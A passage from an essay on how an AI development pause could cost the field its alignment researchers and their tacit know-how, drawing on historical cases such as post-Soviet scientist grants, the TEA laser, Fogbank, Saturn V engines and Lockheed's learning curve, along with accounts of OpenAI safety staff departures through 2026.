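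The grants may explain only part of the gap between 12% and 25%. Scientists who win Western grants probably have foreign colleagues and good records, and might be able to find work in Germany or the United States, so they would have had less reason to consider North Korea even before the grant. Grant holders might also have been more careful about what they told an interviewer. The State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey, so it was evaluating its own work.

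Some evidence suggests that ability alone cannot explain the gap. A 2005 conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that Russian grants did not reduce scientists' willingness to work in these countries. If the gap arose only because more able scientists were less willing to go, winners of Russian grants should have been less willing too. But Western grants may have selected people with foreign contacts as well as ability. A survey taken before and after the grants, or a threshold like the one Soros used, would have given a clearer answer.

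The sample also left out staff at the Russian nuclear ministry's institutes, including some of the people who mattered most, because the ministry refused access. The Carnegie Endowment's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001) describes a separate survey of five nuclear cities and three missile enterprises, which concluded that a significant share of the experts there might sell their services.

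Again, considering such a job was very different from taking one. Schweitzer and colleagues wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold secrets. *Bioweapons from Russia*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, quoted a Pentagon adviser as saying that about 300 people from the Soviet biological weapons programme had emigrated. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. Igor Domaradskij, who had directed one of the programme's institutes, wrote in his memoirs that he was so desperate for work in March 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

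A programme to stop weapons scientists from helping hostile governments also has a much harder target than a programme to preserve a field. The US National Academies noted that one or two spies could do serious damage. A grant scheme that kept 95 of 100 alignment researchers at work during an AI pause would have succeeded, but five weapons scientists working for a hostile government would be a disaster.

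### The mathematicians who went to America

About 30% of the Soviet mathematicians who emigrated settled in the United States, according to the NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Persi Diaconis of Harvard welcomed the Soviet visitors in 1990, saying "It's been fantastic." But they needed jobs, and American universities created few new ones for them.

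In "The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians", Borjas and Doran measured how the arrival of Soviet mathematicians after 1991 affected American ones. The Soviet Union had been isolated for so long that its mathematicians specialised in different subjects from Americans. They published heavily in fields such as differential equations and very little in others, such as statistics. American specialists in differential equations therefore gained many new colleagues and competitors, while statisticians gained few. Borjas and Doran could estimate the newcomers' effect by comparing the two kinds of field.

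The Americans whose work overlapped with the Soviets' published less afterwards. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing, and less likely to write a very highly cited paper. Borjas and Doran add in a later review, *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science* (2014), that many moved to other topics and that new American doctoral students avoided the Soviets' favourite subjects. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the Americans' lost ones, so total US output hardly changed.

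Mathematics may be an extreme case. Ganguli found that Soviet émigrés in chemistry and the life sciences did more to spread new ideas in the United States than those in mathematics and physics. Still, if one country paused AI development and its alignment researchers moved to another, the world might not keep all of their work, because some of them might displace people already there unless someone funded more posts.

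### Designing a grant for an AI pause

The Soviet grants were cheap because local pay was low. Paying an alignment researcher a year's salary at AI company rates would cost hundreds of times as much as Soros's $500, though far fewer people would need support.

His foundation could pay quickly because the rule was simple and it could check publications in a database. The American reemployment programme of 1971, by contrast, had spent only a fifth of its money after almost two years. A publication rule would work badly for alignment research because much of it never appears in a journal. Instead, a funder could work with employers to list eligible staff before a pause began. The list would also need to include junior staff, because they were the first to leave when NIH renewals came late.

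Eligibility can also be too loose. Congressional auditors found that a US Energy Department programme similar to the ISTC gave much of its help to scientists too young to have worked on Soviet weapons (Digges, 2008). The programme was helping Russia and Ukraine train new specialists. Training newcomers defeated the purpose of containing dangerous skills, but it would help a programme meant to keep a field alive. In Ball's survey, Russian scientists worried about how few young people were joining them.

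The work that a grant pays for matters as well. Soros paid scientists to continue their own research, and the number of papers they published suggests that many did. The ISTC paid weapons scientists to do something else. In Ball and Gerber's survey, 61% of respondents said that Western money had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with non-military uses. Neither study tested whether former weapons scientists could still do their old jobs, though the funders would have been better off if they couldn't. An alignment researcher who spent a pause working on medical software might keep her salary and programming skills but fall out of practice at testing AI models.

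### Did small grants work only because Soviet scientists had poor alternatives?

Ganguli's regional results give some support to this objection. Moscow had better-paid jobs outside science and more research funders, and the grant had no detectable effect there on whether people kept publishing, while the effect elsewhere was large. But the margins of error are wide in both places, and in the simpler comparison the difference between Moscow and the rest could easily be due to chance.

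Grants also matter most to people without other money in richer countries. *Does a career grant actually stop brain drain?* (2026), a blog post about a study of career grants, reports that the grants changed little for well-funded scientists heading to top laboratories but helped those without other funding or offers. The study is weaker evidence because it compared winners with losers without a threshold like Soros's. The late NIH renewals fit the same pattern, since they harmed staff only in laboratories with a single main grant.

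However, a scientist's alternative to a grant may be other funding for the same research or a better-paid job outside research. Muscovites had more of both than provincial scientists, who had little of either. During an AI pause, an alignment researcher might find few other funders but several companies eager to hire her as a programmer. A small grant would then do little to keep her, and even a full salary might not be enough if she doubted that the work would resume.

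## What expertise is lost even when the papers survive?

A grant can persuade some specialists to stay, but others will leave anyway and take their tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how, with them. Collins (2001), a sociologist of science, credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with introducing the idea. Researchers have since found examples in work as different as laser-building and veterinary surgery.

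Some tacit knowledge is so basic that nobody notices it. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, gives the example of algebra. A pupil can memorise the rule for moving a number from one side of an equation to the other, but she also has to know that x means the same thing in chalk as in ballpoint, and that it may stand for a different number in the next problem. No teacher could list every rule of this kind, and most pupils manage without such a list.

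### Copying a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at a much higher pressure than earlier ones. It was fairly small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built one before could assemble the simplest version in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them. He later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

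Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Of the 12 links he traced between laboratories, four involved someone going to work or study at the laboratory that had the laser. He also heard of two attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built a laser, and both failed.

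Contact did not guarantee success either. Laboratories often failed after a first visit and had to go back or telephone, partly because the people who had built the lasers did not know which details mattered. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory worked out that another group's laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that everyone had thought unimportant. Details could also seem more important than they were. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British group found such electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought the groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

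Some scientists withheld knowledge on purpose, so not all of what was missing was tacit. The British universities were competing with one another, and several answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything. One scientist said he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Scientists published the early papers mainly to establish who had been first. A later article was much more helpful, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the American laboratory that tried to follow it still phoned its authors first and changed the electrode material as a result. Collins published before he knew whether the American laboratory's laser worked. He also admitted choosing a case that suited his argument, since the field was so new that few people had learned its tricks as students.

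His interviews suggest that a team's knowledge can outlast the team for a while. A Scottish university got its help from Americans who had earned their doctorates eight or ten years earlier in the same research group as one of its staff. If an alignment team broke up during an AI pause, its successors might recover a good deal of its knowledge by calling former members, provided those members still remembered the details and their old employer let them talk.

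### Can a whole profession forget?

The laser builders always had somebody to ask. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designers stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented. A later team would still have the physics and the documents, but with nobody to ask, it would partly have to reinvent the weapons.

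Their evidence was the history of how nuclear weapons developed and spread, and the recollections of designers. They summarised some of it in a 1995 article in The Independent. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had expected the design to be easy once they had the material. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

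The story is good evidence that brilliant theorists can misjudge how much of a job is craft, but weaker evidence that the craft could disappear. Designers looking back on their careers have some incentive to think they would be hard to replace, and politicians who want new weapons programmes have an incentive to agree. MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their own claim, and a later team would have large advantages over the original one because it would know the task was possible and have far better computers.

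Professions also rarely stop practising altogether. After the United States ended nuclear testing, the weapons scientists who stayed turned to computer simulation and tried to train a new generation to maintain weapons without testing them. Gusterson (2005) describes how even choosing a new glue for an ageing weapon could frighten design teams, who were unsure whether the weapon would still work. During a pause, alignment researchers who could still test existing AI models would have to guess only about the more capable systems that came later.

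### Fogbank

The US government has had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the government made Fogbank in the 1980s, kept few records of the process, and later dismantled the factory except for a small pilot plant. By 2000, when it began a programme to refurbish the warheads, almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Because much of the paperwork was missing too, Fogbank is only partly a case of lost tacit knowledge.

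The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, anticipated the problem. It planned to open a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, to experiment in the pilot plant meanwhile, and to look into a substitute for Fogbank that would be easier to make. But the factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for practice. The NNSA stopped funding the pilot plant after 2003, though it restored some funding in 2004. It dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In a review of an earlier warhead programme, the NNSA had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often a bad assumption.

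In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with the final batches, and the first refurbished warhead, due that September, was a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to solving the production problems and $23 million to developing the substitute after all. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant on stand-by, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills. The total was about 2% of the roughly $3 billion the NNSA then expected the whole programme to cost.

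GAO blamed the delay on poor management. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which was arguing against a senator who wanted new weapons facilities, thought management had mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. Both explanations can be true, because the NNSA had lost the know-how and needed two years of practice, but had allowed only one year before its deadline. Better managers would have avoided the delay, but they would still have had to pay people to relearn the process.

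### The engines of the Saturn V

According to The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle*, the National Archives hold hundreds of thousands of pages on the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, but no archive has a complete set of drawings, and there never was one. Contractors kept much of the detailed paperwork themselves, and once their contracts ended they usually had no duty to preserve it. They also scrapped the special tools. The article calls the popular story that NASA lost or destroyed the blueprints, and so could never build another Saturn V, partly true.

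The F-1 engines, five of which powered the rocket's first stage, fared much better. Rocketdyne, which built them, put together 20 volumes of records when the programme ended. It also taped interviews with the people who had designed and made the engines, asking which parts had been difficult and what tricks they had learned. The drawings alone would not have been enough, because skilled welders had built the engines largely by hand and each engine had quirks that nobody had written down.

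The interviews could save only some of this expertise. Spinardi and MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A welder can tell an interviewer that she heats one joint before another, and anyone can read that later. But she may not be able to explain how she can tell from the look of the metal that a weld is about to fail, and a beginner would have to learn that by working beside her.

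In 1992, 19 years after the last Saturn V flew, Rocketdyne estimated that it could start making an improved version of the rocket's F-1 engine for $315 million, less than a fifth of the $1.77 billion, in the same dollars, that the original had cost to develop. The company still employed 248 people with experience of the engine and could call on another 76 who had retired. It said it had already restarted production of the Delta rocket's engines after a gap of 21 years. But Rocketdyne was hoping for a contract, so it had reason to be optimistic. The estimate also apparently left out the cost of reactivating the special test stands, and it was never tested.

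By 2013 NASA was taking old F-1 engines apart to train its younger engineers, who had less experience with kerosene-burning engines, according to a NASA release carried by SpaceRef. At the same time, Rocketdyne and a partner company were studying a modern version. According to Day's *A mighty thunderous silence*, they wanted to cut one major section from 5,600 parts to 40 and eliminate the hand welding. The old welders' skill would have been lost, but the new design would not have needed it. Some of what alignment researchers know today may also be out of date in a few years. A pause would slow this, because researchers would keep working with the same models.

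### A formula for forgetting

Economists have tried to measure how fast an organisation loses its experience. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, used records of the hours Lockheed's workers spent on each L-1011 TriStar, an airliner built between 1970 and 1984. Factories usually need less labour for each plane as they build more, and at first Lockheed did too. The 112th plane, built in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had needed. Then the hours began to rise. Demand for airliners was very unsteady, and Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, so it repeatedly lost trained workers and had to train new ones.

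The usual learning curve can't explain the rise, because it counts every plane a company has ever built as equally useful experience. Benkard used a formula in which experience fades:

E(t+1) = d × E(t) + q(t)

Here E(t) is the company's experience at the start of a month, measured in planes, and q(t) is the number of planes it builds that month. The share of its experience it keeps from one month to the next is d. If d were 1, no experience would fade, and the formula would give the usual learning curve. His main estimate of d was 0.96, so Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience every month.

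If production stops, q is zero, and a fraction 0.96^n of the experience remains after n months. Benkard also estimated that labour per plane is proportional to experience to the power of −0.63, so the two estimates together give how much more labour the next plane would need.

| Months without production | Experience left | Labour needed for the next plane |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 78% | 17% more |
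| 12 | 61% | 36% more |
| 36 | 23% | About 2.5 times as much |

The last row is an extrapolation, because Lockheed never halted production for as long as three years. It is also sensitive to small changes in d. When Benkard treated all versions of the plane as identical, he estimated d at 0.952 instead of 0.96, and at that rate only 17% would be left after 36 months.

Recovery is also slow. Suppose a factory has built two planes a month for many years. Its experience levels off at 50 planes, where the 4% it loses each month equals the two planes it gains (0.04 × 50 = 2). A 12-month stop reduces this to about 31. If the factory then goes back to two planes a month, the gap of 19 shrinks by 4% a month, and closing half of it takes about 17 months.

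Benkard tested other explanations for the rising hours, including a strike in late 1977 and changes in the price of materials, and none fitted nearly as well. But part of the rise came from a shorter version of the plane that Lockheed introduced in 1978. He estimated that experience with one version was worth only about 70% as much when building the other, although the same workers built both in the same factories. The first of the new planes therefore took about 25% more labour than another of the old kind would have. Similarly, alignment researchers who had spent a pause working on old models might find that only part of their skill carried over to the first new one.

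### Why a research team is different

The 4% describes a company and shouldn't be applied to a research team. Much of the loss came from people leaving or changing jobs rather than from forgetting. Lockheed's union contract made this worse with a rule that alignment teams don't have, which let senior workers claim better posts when they came up and take junior workers' posts during layoffs. One job opening could set off as many as ten moves, and each person who moved had to learn new work.

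The rate also differs widely between industries. Two earlier studies, one of wartime shipbuilding, had estimated d at between 0.75 and 0.85, which would leave a company with at most about 15% of its experience after a year. Benkard knew of documented forgetting in only three industries: aircraft, ships and service franchises. All three have high staff turnover and depend on many people repeating the same tasks. Researchers repeat tasks much less, and a computer program does not get slower because nobody has run it for a year.

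Research teams do not necessarily forget more slowly than aircraft factories. A factory has thousands of workers, so losing one hardly matters. In a team of six, one person may be the only one who understands a particular method, so the team could keep all of its experience for two years and then lose a large part of it when that person leaves. A smooth monthly rate of forgetting would be misleading for such a team, even if somebody could estimate it.

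Benkard suspected that companies could influence the rate, for instance by keeping workers on when there was too little work. For an AI pause, this probably matters more than the exact value of d. A team that kept its staff and continued experimenting with existing models might lose very little expertise.

### What an alignment team would leave behind

Suppose Irene's team, which tests how language models behave when they seem to be watched, breaks up after two years. It leaves behind its papers, code, experiment logs and, if the company keeps them, the models. This is more than the laser builders had to work with. Someone copying a laser could overlook a part such as the transformer because nobody thought it mattered, but a complete copy of Irene's code contains every setting, including those whose importance she never noticed. A stranger with the same code and model could probably repeat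 her experiment and get much the same result.

The stranger would have more trouble with the next experiment. A newer model might need different questions, and Irene would have learned from many failed attempts which strange answers reflected a real change in behaviour and which came from clumsy wording or a bug. Papers seldom describe failed attempts. The stranger could see from the logs that she gave up on a method in March, but not why. This judgement is hard to write down, and a new colleague would learn it most easily by sitting next to her while she looked through the results.

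Some alignment research also involves training models, for example to plant a hidden fault in one and see whether a test can find it. With a large model, this takes engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together for weeks and decide whether a sudden jump in errors is harmless or a reason to start again. They learn much of this on the job, and many of them work on capabilities research. Under a cap on new models, they could practise only on systems below the limit. If these engineers left for other industries, alignment researchers would lose help that came from outside their own teams.

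The people with the most hands-on knowledge may be the most likely to leave. If junior staff left first, as they did when NIH grant renewals came late, a company could keep all its senior researchers and still lose the people who knew how to run the experiments.

Written records can also be lost. Apollo's contractors could throw away their drawings when their contracts ended, and an AI company that closed an alignment team might be just as free to delete its logs or refuse outsiders access to its models. A funder or government could deal with this fairly cheaply by requiring companies to keep the files. Interviews like Rocketdyne's would cost a little more and would have to happen before people left.

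Researchers could measure how much alignment research depends on tacit knowledge by asking outside teams to reproduce its results. Such figures are hard to find, and a simple success rate would be difficult to interpret. A team might fail because it lacked know-how, because it had no access to the original model, or because the result was wrong. Collins's laser study suggests a better comparison. Several teams would get the paper, the code and the model, and try to reproduce the result without help. The teams that failed would then talk to the original researchers and try again. If many succeeded the second time, the papers and code must have left out something important. A company could do a smaller version before a pause began by handing each project to a colleague who had never worked on it and writing down the answer to every question she asked.

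## What other jobs could alignment researchers take?

Whether alignment researchers left the field during an AI pause would depend partly on who else wanted to hire them, and those who left would take their unwritten know-how with them. Their profession is small. According to a public list of AI safety organisations, last updated in September 2025, about 600 people did technical work full-time, twice the estimate for 2022, and another 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar subjects. The table sorts the technical staff roughly by employer.

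| Employer | Technical staff | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 | 15% |
| Universities | 130 | 21% |
| Government bodies, mainly Britain's AI Security Institute | 50 | 8% |
| Non-profits and smaller companies | 350 | 56% |

The compiler guessed most of these numbers from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The list includes one training organisation twice, but it probably leaves out more people than it double-counts. It shows ten people at one Berkeley research centre, but a member of the centre said that it had about 18, and that many Chinese groups were missing from the list. One critic thought the true total might be one and a half to two times the list's total.

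The company figures are the least certain. *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, gives her count of safety staff as roughly 373 out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, compared with 15 people there in the 2025 list. OpenAI may have hired some people in the meantime, but most of the difference probably comes from the definition of "safety", which can cover staff who write usage policies or block harmful requests as well as alignment researchers.

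Outsiders can't calculate safety's share of the AI companies' research from publications, because the companies keep most of their work on improving language models secret. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of 378 blog posts and papers from three companies, and found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Readers pointed out that it had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work.

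Companies pay their own alignment teams, while non-profits and many university groups rely on a few donors. The best known is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Only a few dozen people worldwide decide on grants for AI safety.

### Who is hiring?

The market for people who can build AI systems is far larger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million US advertisements for AI development jobs between January 2010 and February 2026, an average of about 100,000 a year. Many of these jobs would not suit an alignment researcher, and some employers advertise the same post twice. Even so, if all 600 technical staff lost their jobs at once, they would add very little to the competition for such work.

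Jobs within AI safety are much harder to get, at least for beginners. Fellowships, which are short research programmes for people entering the field, were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, several times the number of technical posts on the list. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Organisations struggle, however, to find enough experienced researchers to supervise newcomers, and better AI tools have also made employers keener to hire senior people. If a company closed its alignment team, a non-profit might be glad to hire the team's leader but have no place for its most junior members.

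Government jobs are open to fewer people than the table suggests. Some require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree, and policy work usually means living in Washington or Brussels.

Pay differs widely too. Fortune (2025) reported that demand for leading AI researchers had far outgrown supply, which raises pay for anyone with the right skills, including alignment researchers. Companies also pay partly in shares, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Non-profits and universities have no shares to offer, and advertised salary ranges usually leave shares out, so those ranges understate what a researcher would give up by leaving a company.

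### When would a researcher leave?

A simple rule combines pay with the other things a researcher cares about. She stays as long as

W + M > O − C

where W is her pay and M is the value she places on the work, measured as the pay cut she would accept in order to do it. O is the value to her of her outside option, and C is the cost of switching, such as moving house or learning new skills. O is not just a salary. If she would dislike the other job, or think it wrong, she values it at less than it pays.

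Irene, the invented researcher who tests language models at a company in San Francisco, could join her employer's capabilities team or maintain software for a bank. Samir, also invented, studies the inner workings of models at a non-profit in Berkeley and could become an ordinary programmer. The figures below are made up and are in thousands of dollars a year.

| Choice | Pay | Value placed on the work | Cost of switching | Total |
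|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Irene stays | 500 | +150 | 0 | 650 |
| Irene joins the capabilities team | 700 | −200 | 20 | 480 |
| Irene joins the bank | 350 | 0 | 50 | 300 |
| Samir stays | 160 | +180 | 0 | 340 |
| Samir becomes a programmer | 300 | 0 | 40 | 260 |

Irene turns down a capabilities research job that pays 200 more because she thinks it would make AI more dangerous. A colleague with the same pay and interests who saw no harm in that research would value the job at 680 and would already have taken it.

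Suppose the company loses revenue and cuts the alignment team's pay by 200. Staying is now worth 450 to Irene, and she moves to the capabilities team despite her objection. But if a pause has stopped that team from hiring, her best alternative is the bank, which is worth 300 to her, so she stays. A fall in the company's share price, by contrast, would cut pay in both teams. If both lost the same amount, Irene would stay until the loss passed 350, and then she would go to the bank.

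Samir earns about half what he could get elsewhere, and stays because he cares about the work. If his grant ended and his pay stopped, staying would be worth only 180 to him and he would leave. A donor could keep him by paying anything over 80, half his old salary, provided he could live on it. But if he came to doubt that his research would ever resume, and M fell from 180 to 80, he would want a salary of more than 180, which is more than he earned before.

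For some researchers, the main barrier to switching jobs is legal. Someone on an H-1B, a common American work visa, generally has up to 60 days after losing their job to find another employer to sponsor them. A personal grant would not provide sponsorship, so a funder would have to pay them through an organisation that could. Contracts can also be a barrier. Fortune reported that Google DeepMind bars some of its AI researchers from joining rival companies for six to 12 months after they leave. Such a clause would delay a move to another company's alignment team but probably not a move to a bank, so it could push a researcher out of the field.

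The rule treats each person's decision as independent, but M depends on colleagues. When choosing a post, the stem-cell scientists ranked a network of collaborators above state funding. If Irene's two closest collaborators left, her pay would stay the same, but the work might be worth much less to her.

### Physicists, engineers and biologists

The rule also helps in comparing alignment researchers with the specialists in three of the historical cases.

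| | Alignment researchers, 2026 | Collider physicists, 1993 | Apollo engineers, about 1970 | Stem-cell biologists, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable skills | Programming and machine learning, wanted in many industries | Computing and mathematics; accelerator design much less so | Narrow specialities that other employers distrusted | Laboratory methods useful in most of biology |
| Dependence on one facility | Partial: a few companies control the most advanced models | Very high for the Texas staff, lower for university groups | Many sites, but mostly one customer, the US government | Low: many laboratories could grow the cells |
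| Number of employers | About 70 organisations, most of them tiny | A few accelerator laboratories and many universities | Many companies, all cutting staff together | Many universities, some companies, later several states |
| Pay elsewhere | Often higher, especially for non-profit staff | Higher in finance, for those who could get in | About a fifth lower for many who found work | No good figures |
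| Visas | Important for foreign staff in the US | Important for some, such as the Russians in Texas | Rarely mentioned | Important: 58% of the young scientists surveyed were born abroad |
| Commitment to the mission | Strong in many cases, sometimes a reason to resign | Strong, but no other machine could do the same work | Mixed: under half of those offered another aerospace job took it | Strong enough that some raised private money |

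Apollo engineers had trouble leaving their industry, and those who left usually lost income, so a programme that found them jobs at least addressed a real difficulty. Experienced alignment researchers, however, can leave easily, and many would earn more if they did, so they stay mainly because they value the work.

The collider physicists seem closer to alignment researchers, since they also had skills that banks and software companies wanted. But after the cancellation, they had no machine for the research they had come to Texas to do. An alignment researcher with access to existing models would be more like the stem-cell biologists, who still had their older cell lines.

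The comparison is weakest on pay, partly because the alignment researchers' advantage depends on a shortage of people who can program and train models, which may not last. If AI systems took over more of that work, Samir's alternative job might pay 200 instead of 300. He would then be easier to keep, but worse off if his grant ended.

### Capabilities research as the alternative

An alignment researcher's nearest alternative is capabilities research, which uses nearly the same skills, is often done in the same building, and may add to the danger she was trying to reduce. In most of the historical cases, a specialist who left was a loss to her field but did not work against it. Physicists who went to Wall Street, for example, did not make physics research harder. The closest parallel is the Soviet weapons scientists, whom Western governments paid partly to stop them from working for somebody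 else.

How bad this is depends on where one draws the line between the two kinds of work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) points out that some of the most effective ways of stopping today's models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from people studying the long-term risks. These methods also make the models easier to sell, so alignment research has probably helped AI companies grow. A researcher who joined a capabilities team might likewise make its models more reliable. A reader of Finke's post argued that the companies' safety teams do nothing that could prevent human extinction and that the world would be slightly safer without them. Anyone who agreed would not object to those teams breaking up, but might still worry about where the staff went next.

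A worldwide halt on training more capable models would remove at least some capabilities jobs just when alignment teams were under pressure. That would make it easier to keep people like Irene. The other cases have no close counterpart to this; when the SSC ended, for example, finance kept hiring. Some capabilities jobs would survive a pause, because companies would still want to make existing models cheaper and build products with them. If only the United States paused, Irene might also get offers from companies abroad.

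People also move in the other direction. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic doing research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. His resignation therefore took someone away from capabilities research rather than alignment. He has the skills to do alignment work, but his public statement did not mention plans to do it.

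### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has dissolved or reorganised its safety teams several times since 2024. These changes are small natural experiments in where researchers go when something other than their own plans disrupts their jobs. They are not funding shocks, because the company was growing and could have paid everyone.

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, and the company dissolved the Superalignment team they had led. OpenAI had formed the team the year before to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance staff in April, told Fortune that the number of people working on long-term safety at the company fell from about 30 to about 16 in less than eight months that year. His figures are approximate, and he is a critic of the company. Some of those who stayed moved to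 teams where they could do similar work.

Pay does not seem to have been the reason. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo thought his former colleagues were "individually giving up", and described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks. In terms of the rule, W stayed the same and M fell. A company could lose its alignment team the same way during an AI pause, even without cutting the budget, if the staff stopped believing that anyone would act on their results.

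Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, in a job almost identical to his old one, according to Fortune (2024). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. About six months later he left Anthropic for a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, according to Fortune (2025). The startup had not yet announced what it would make, so someone counting where researchers had gone could not have classified Schulman with confidence that spring, though at the end of 2024 they would have put him in alignment research.

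OpenAI's safety staff went through several more changes in 2026:

| Date | Event | Where the people went |
|---|---|---|
| January | Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead, leaves | Anthropic |
| February | OpenAI disbands its mission alignment team of about seven | Other teams at OpenAI |
| July | Johannes Heidecke, Sandhini Agarwal, Joshua Achiam and Chloé Bakalar leave or announce that they are leaving | Not reported |
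| About the start of October | OpenAI fires Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang | Not reported |

In *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, Brandom (2026) saw Vallone's move as part of a steady flow of alignment researchers from OpenAI to Anthropic. In *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, Chang (2026) also reported that several former OpenAI staff had gone to Anthropic.

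In the February case, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that all seven employees had moved to other teams. A company spokesperson said they were doing similar work but could not say exactly where, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. A head count would show no losses, but an outsider could not tell whether any of the seven had moved to capabilities work. The team's name is also misleading, since its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AI benefit humanity, which is not the same as alignment research.

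Achiam, who had led that team, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and announced in July that he was leaving after nearly nine years. He believed he could now pursue OpenAI's mission from outside a leading AI company, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026). Bakalar had been OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist. Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left as the company put its safety teams under a research vice-president. This was the second such merger in less than two years, according to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams there, also left.

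The three people fired in the autumn had not chosen to leave, so their cases are not evidence of what they wanted to do instead. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) and Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It denied firing them for raising concerns. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, although talking to METR was part of his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Wang's warning that the remaining staff would be afraid to speak. If she is right, the firings could lead others to leave.

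### Counting the destinations

These reports and public profiles name 22 people who left OpenAI's safety, governance or ethics staff between 2024 and October 2026. The table shows where each first settled, if known.

| Destination | People | Names |
|---|---:|---|
| Safety or alignment work at another AI company | 4 | Leike, Schulman, Vallone, Pavel Izmailov |
| A new AI company | 1 | Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
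| A non-profit | 1 | Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project |
| Finance | 1 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, who started an investment fund |
| Government | 0 | — |
| No destination given | 15 | Seven others named by Goldman, William Saunders, and the seven who left in July and October 2026 |

All four people in the first row went to Anthropic. Izmailov is a borderline case because he first listed xAI as his next employer, then replaced it with Anthropic, where he works on supervising advanced models. Most of those whose destination is known stayed close to their old subject, which is encouraging, but they are only seven out of 22. Journalists are also more likely to report that a famous researcher has joined a rival than that an unknown one has moved to an ordinary software company. The table can't include people who moved to capabilities work without leaving OpenAI.

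Anthropic also attracts people from the non-profit sector. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains his move from the funder to a job helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He stayed in the field, but the organisations outside the companies have one fewer person working on alignment.

OpenAI's former staff could continue their work because a nearby competitor wanted to hire them. An industry-wide pause might put all such competitors under pressure at once. This happened to aerospace companies in 1970, and many of their engineers could no longer move to another company.

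### Moving to another country

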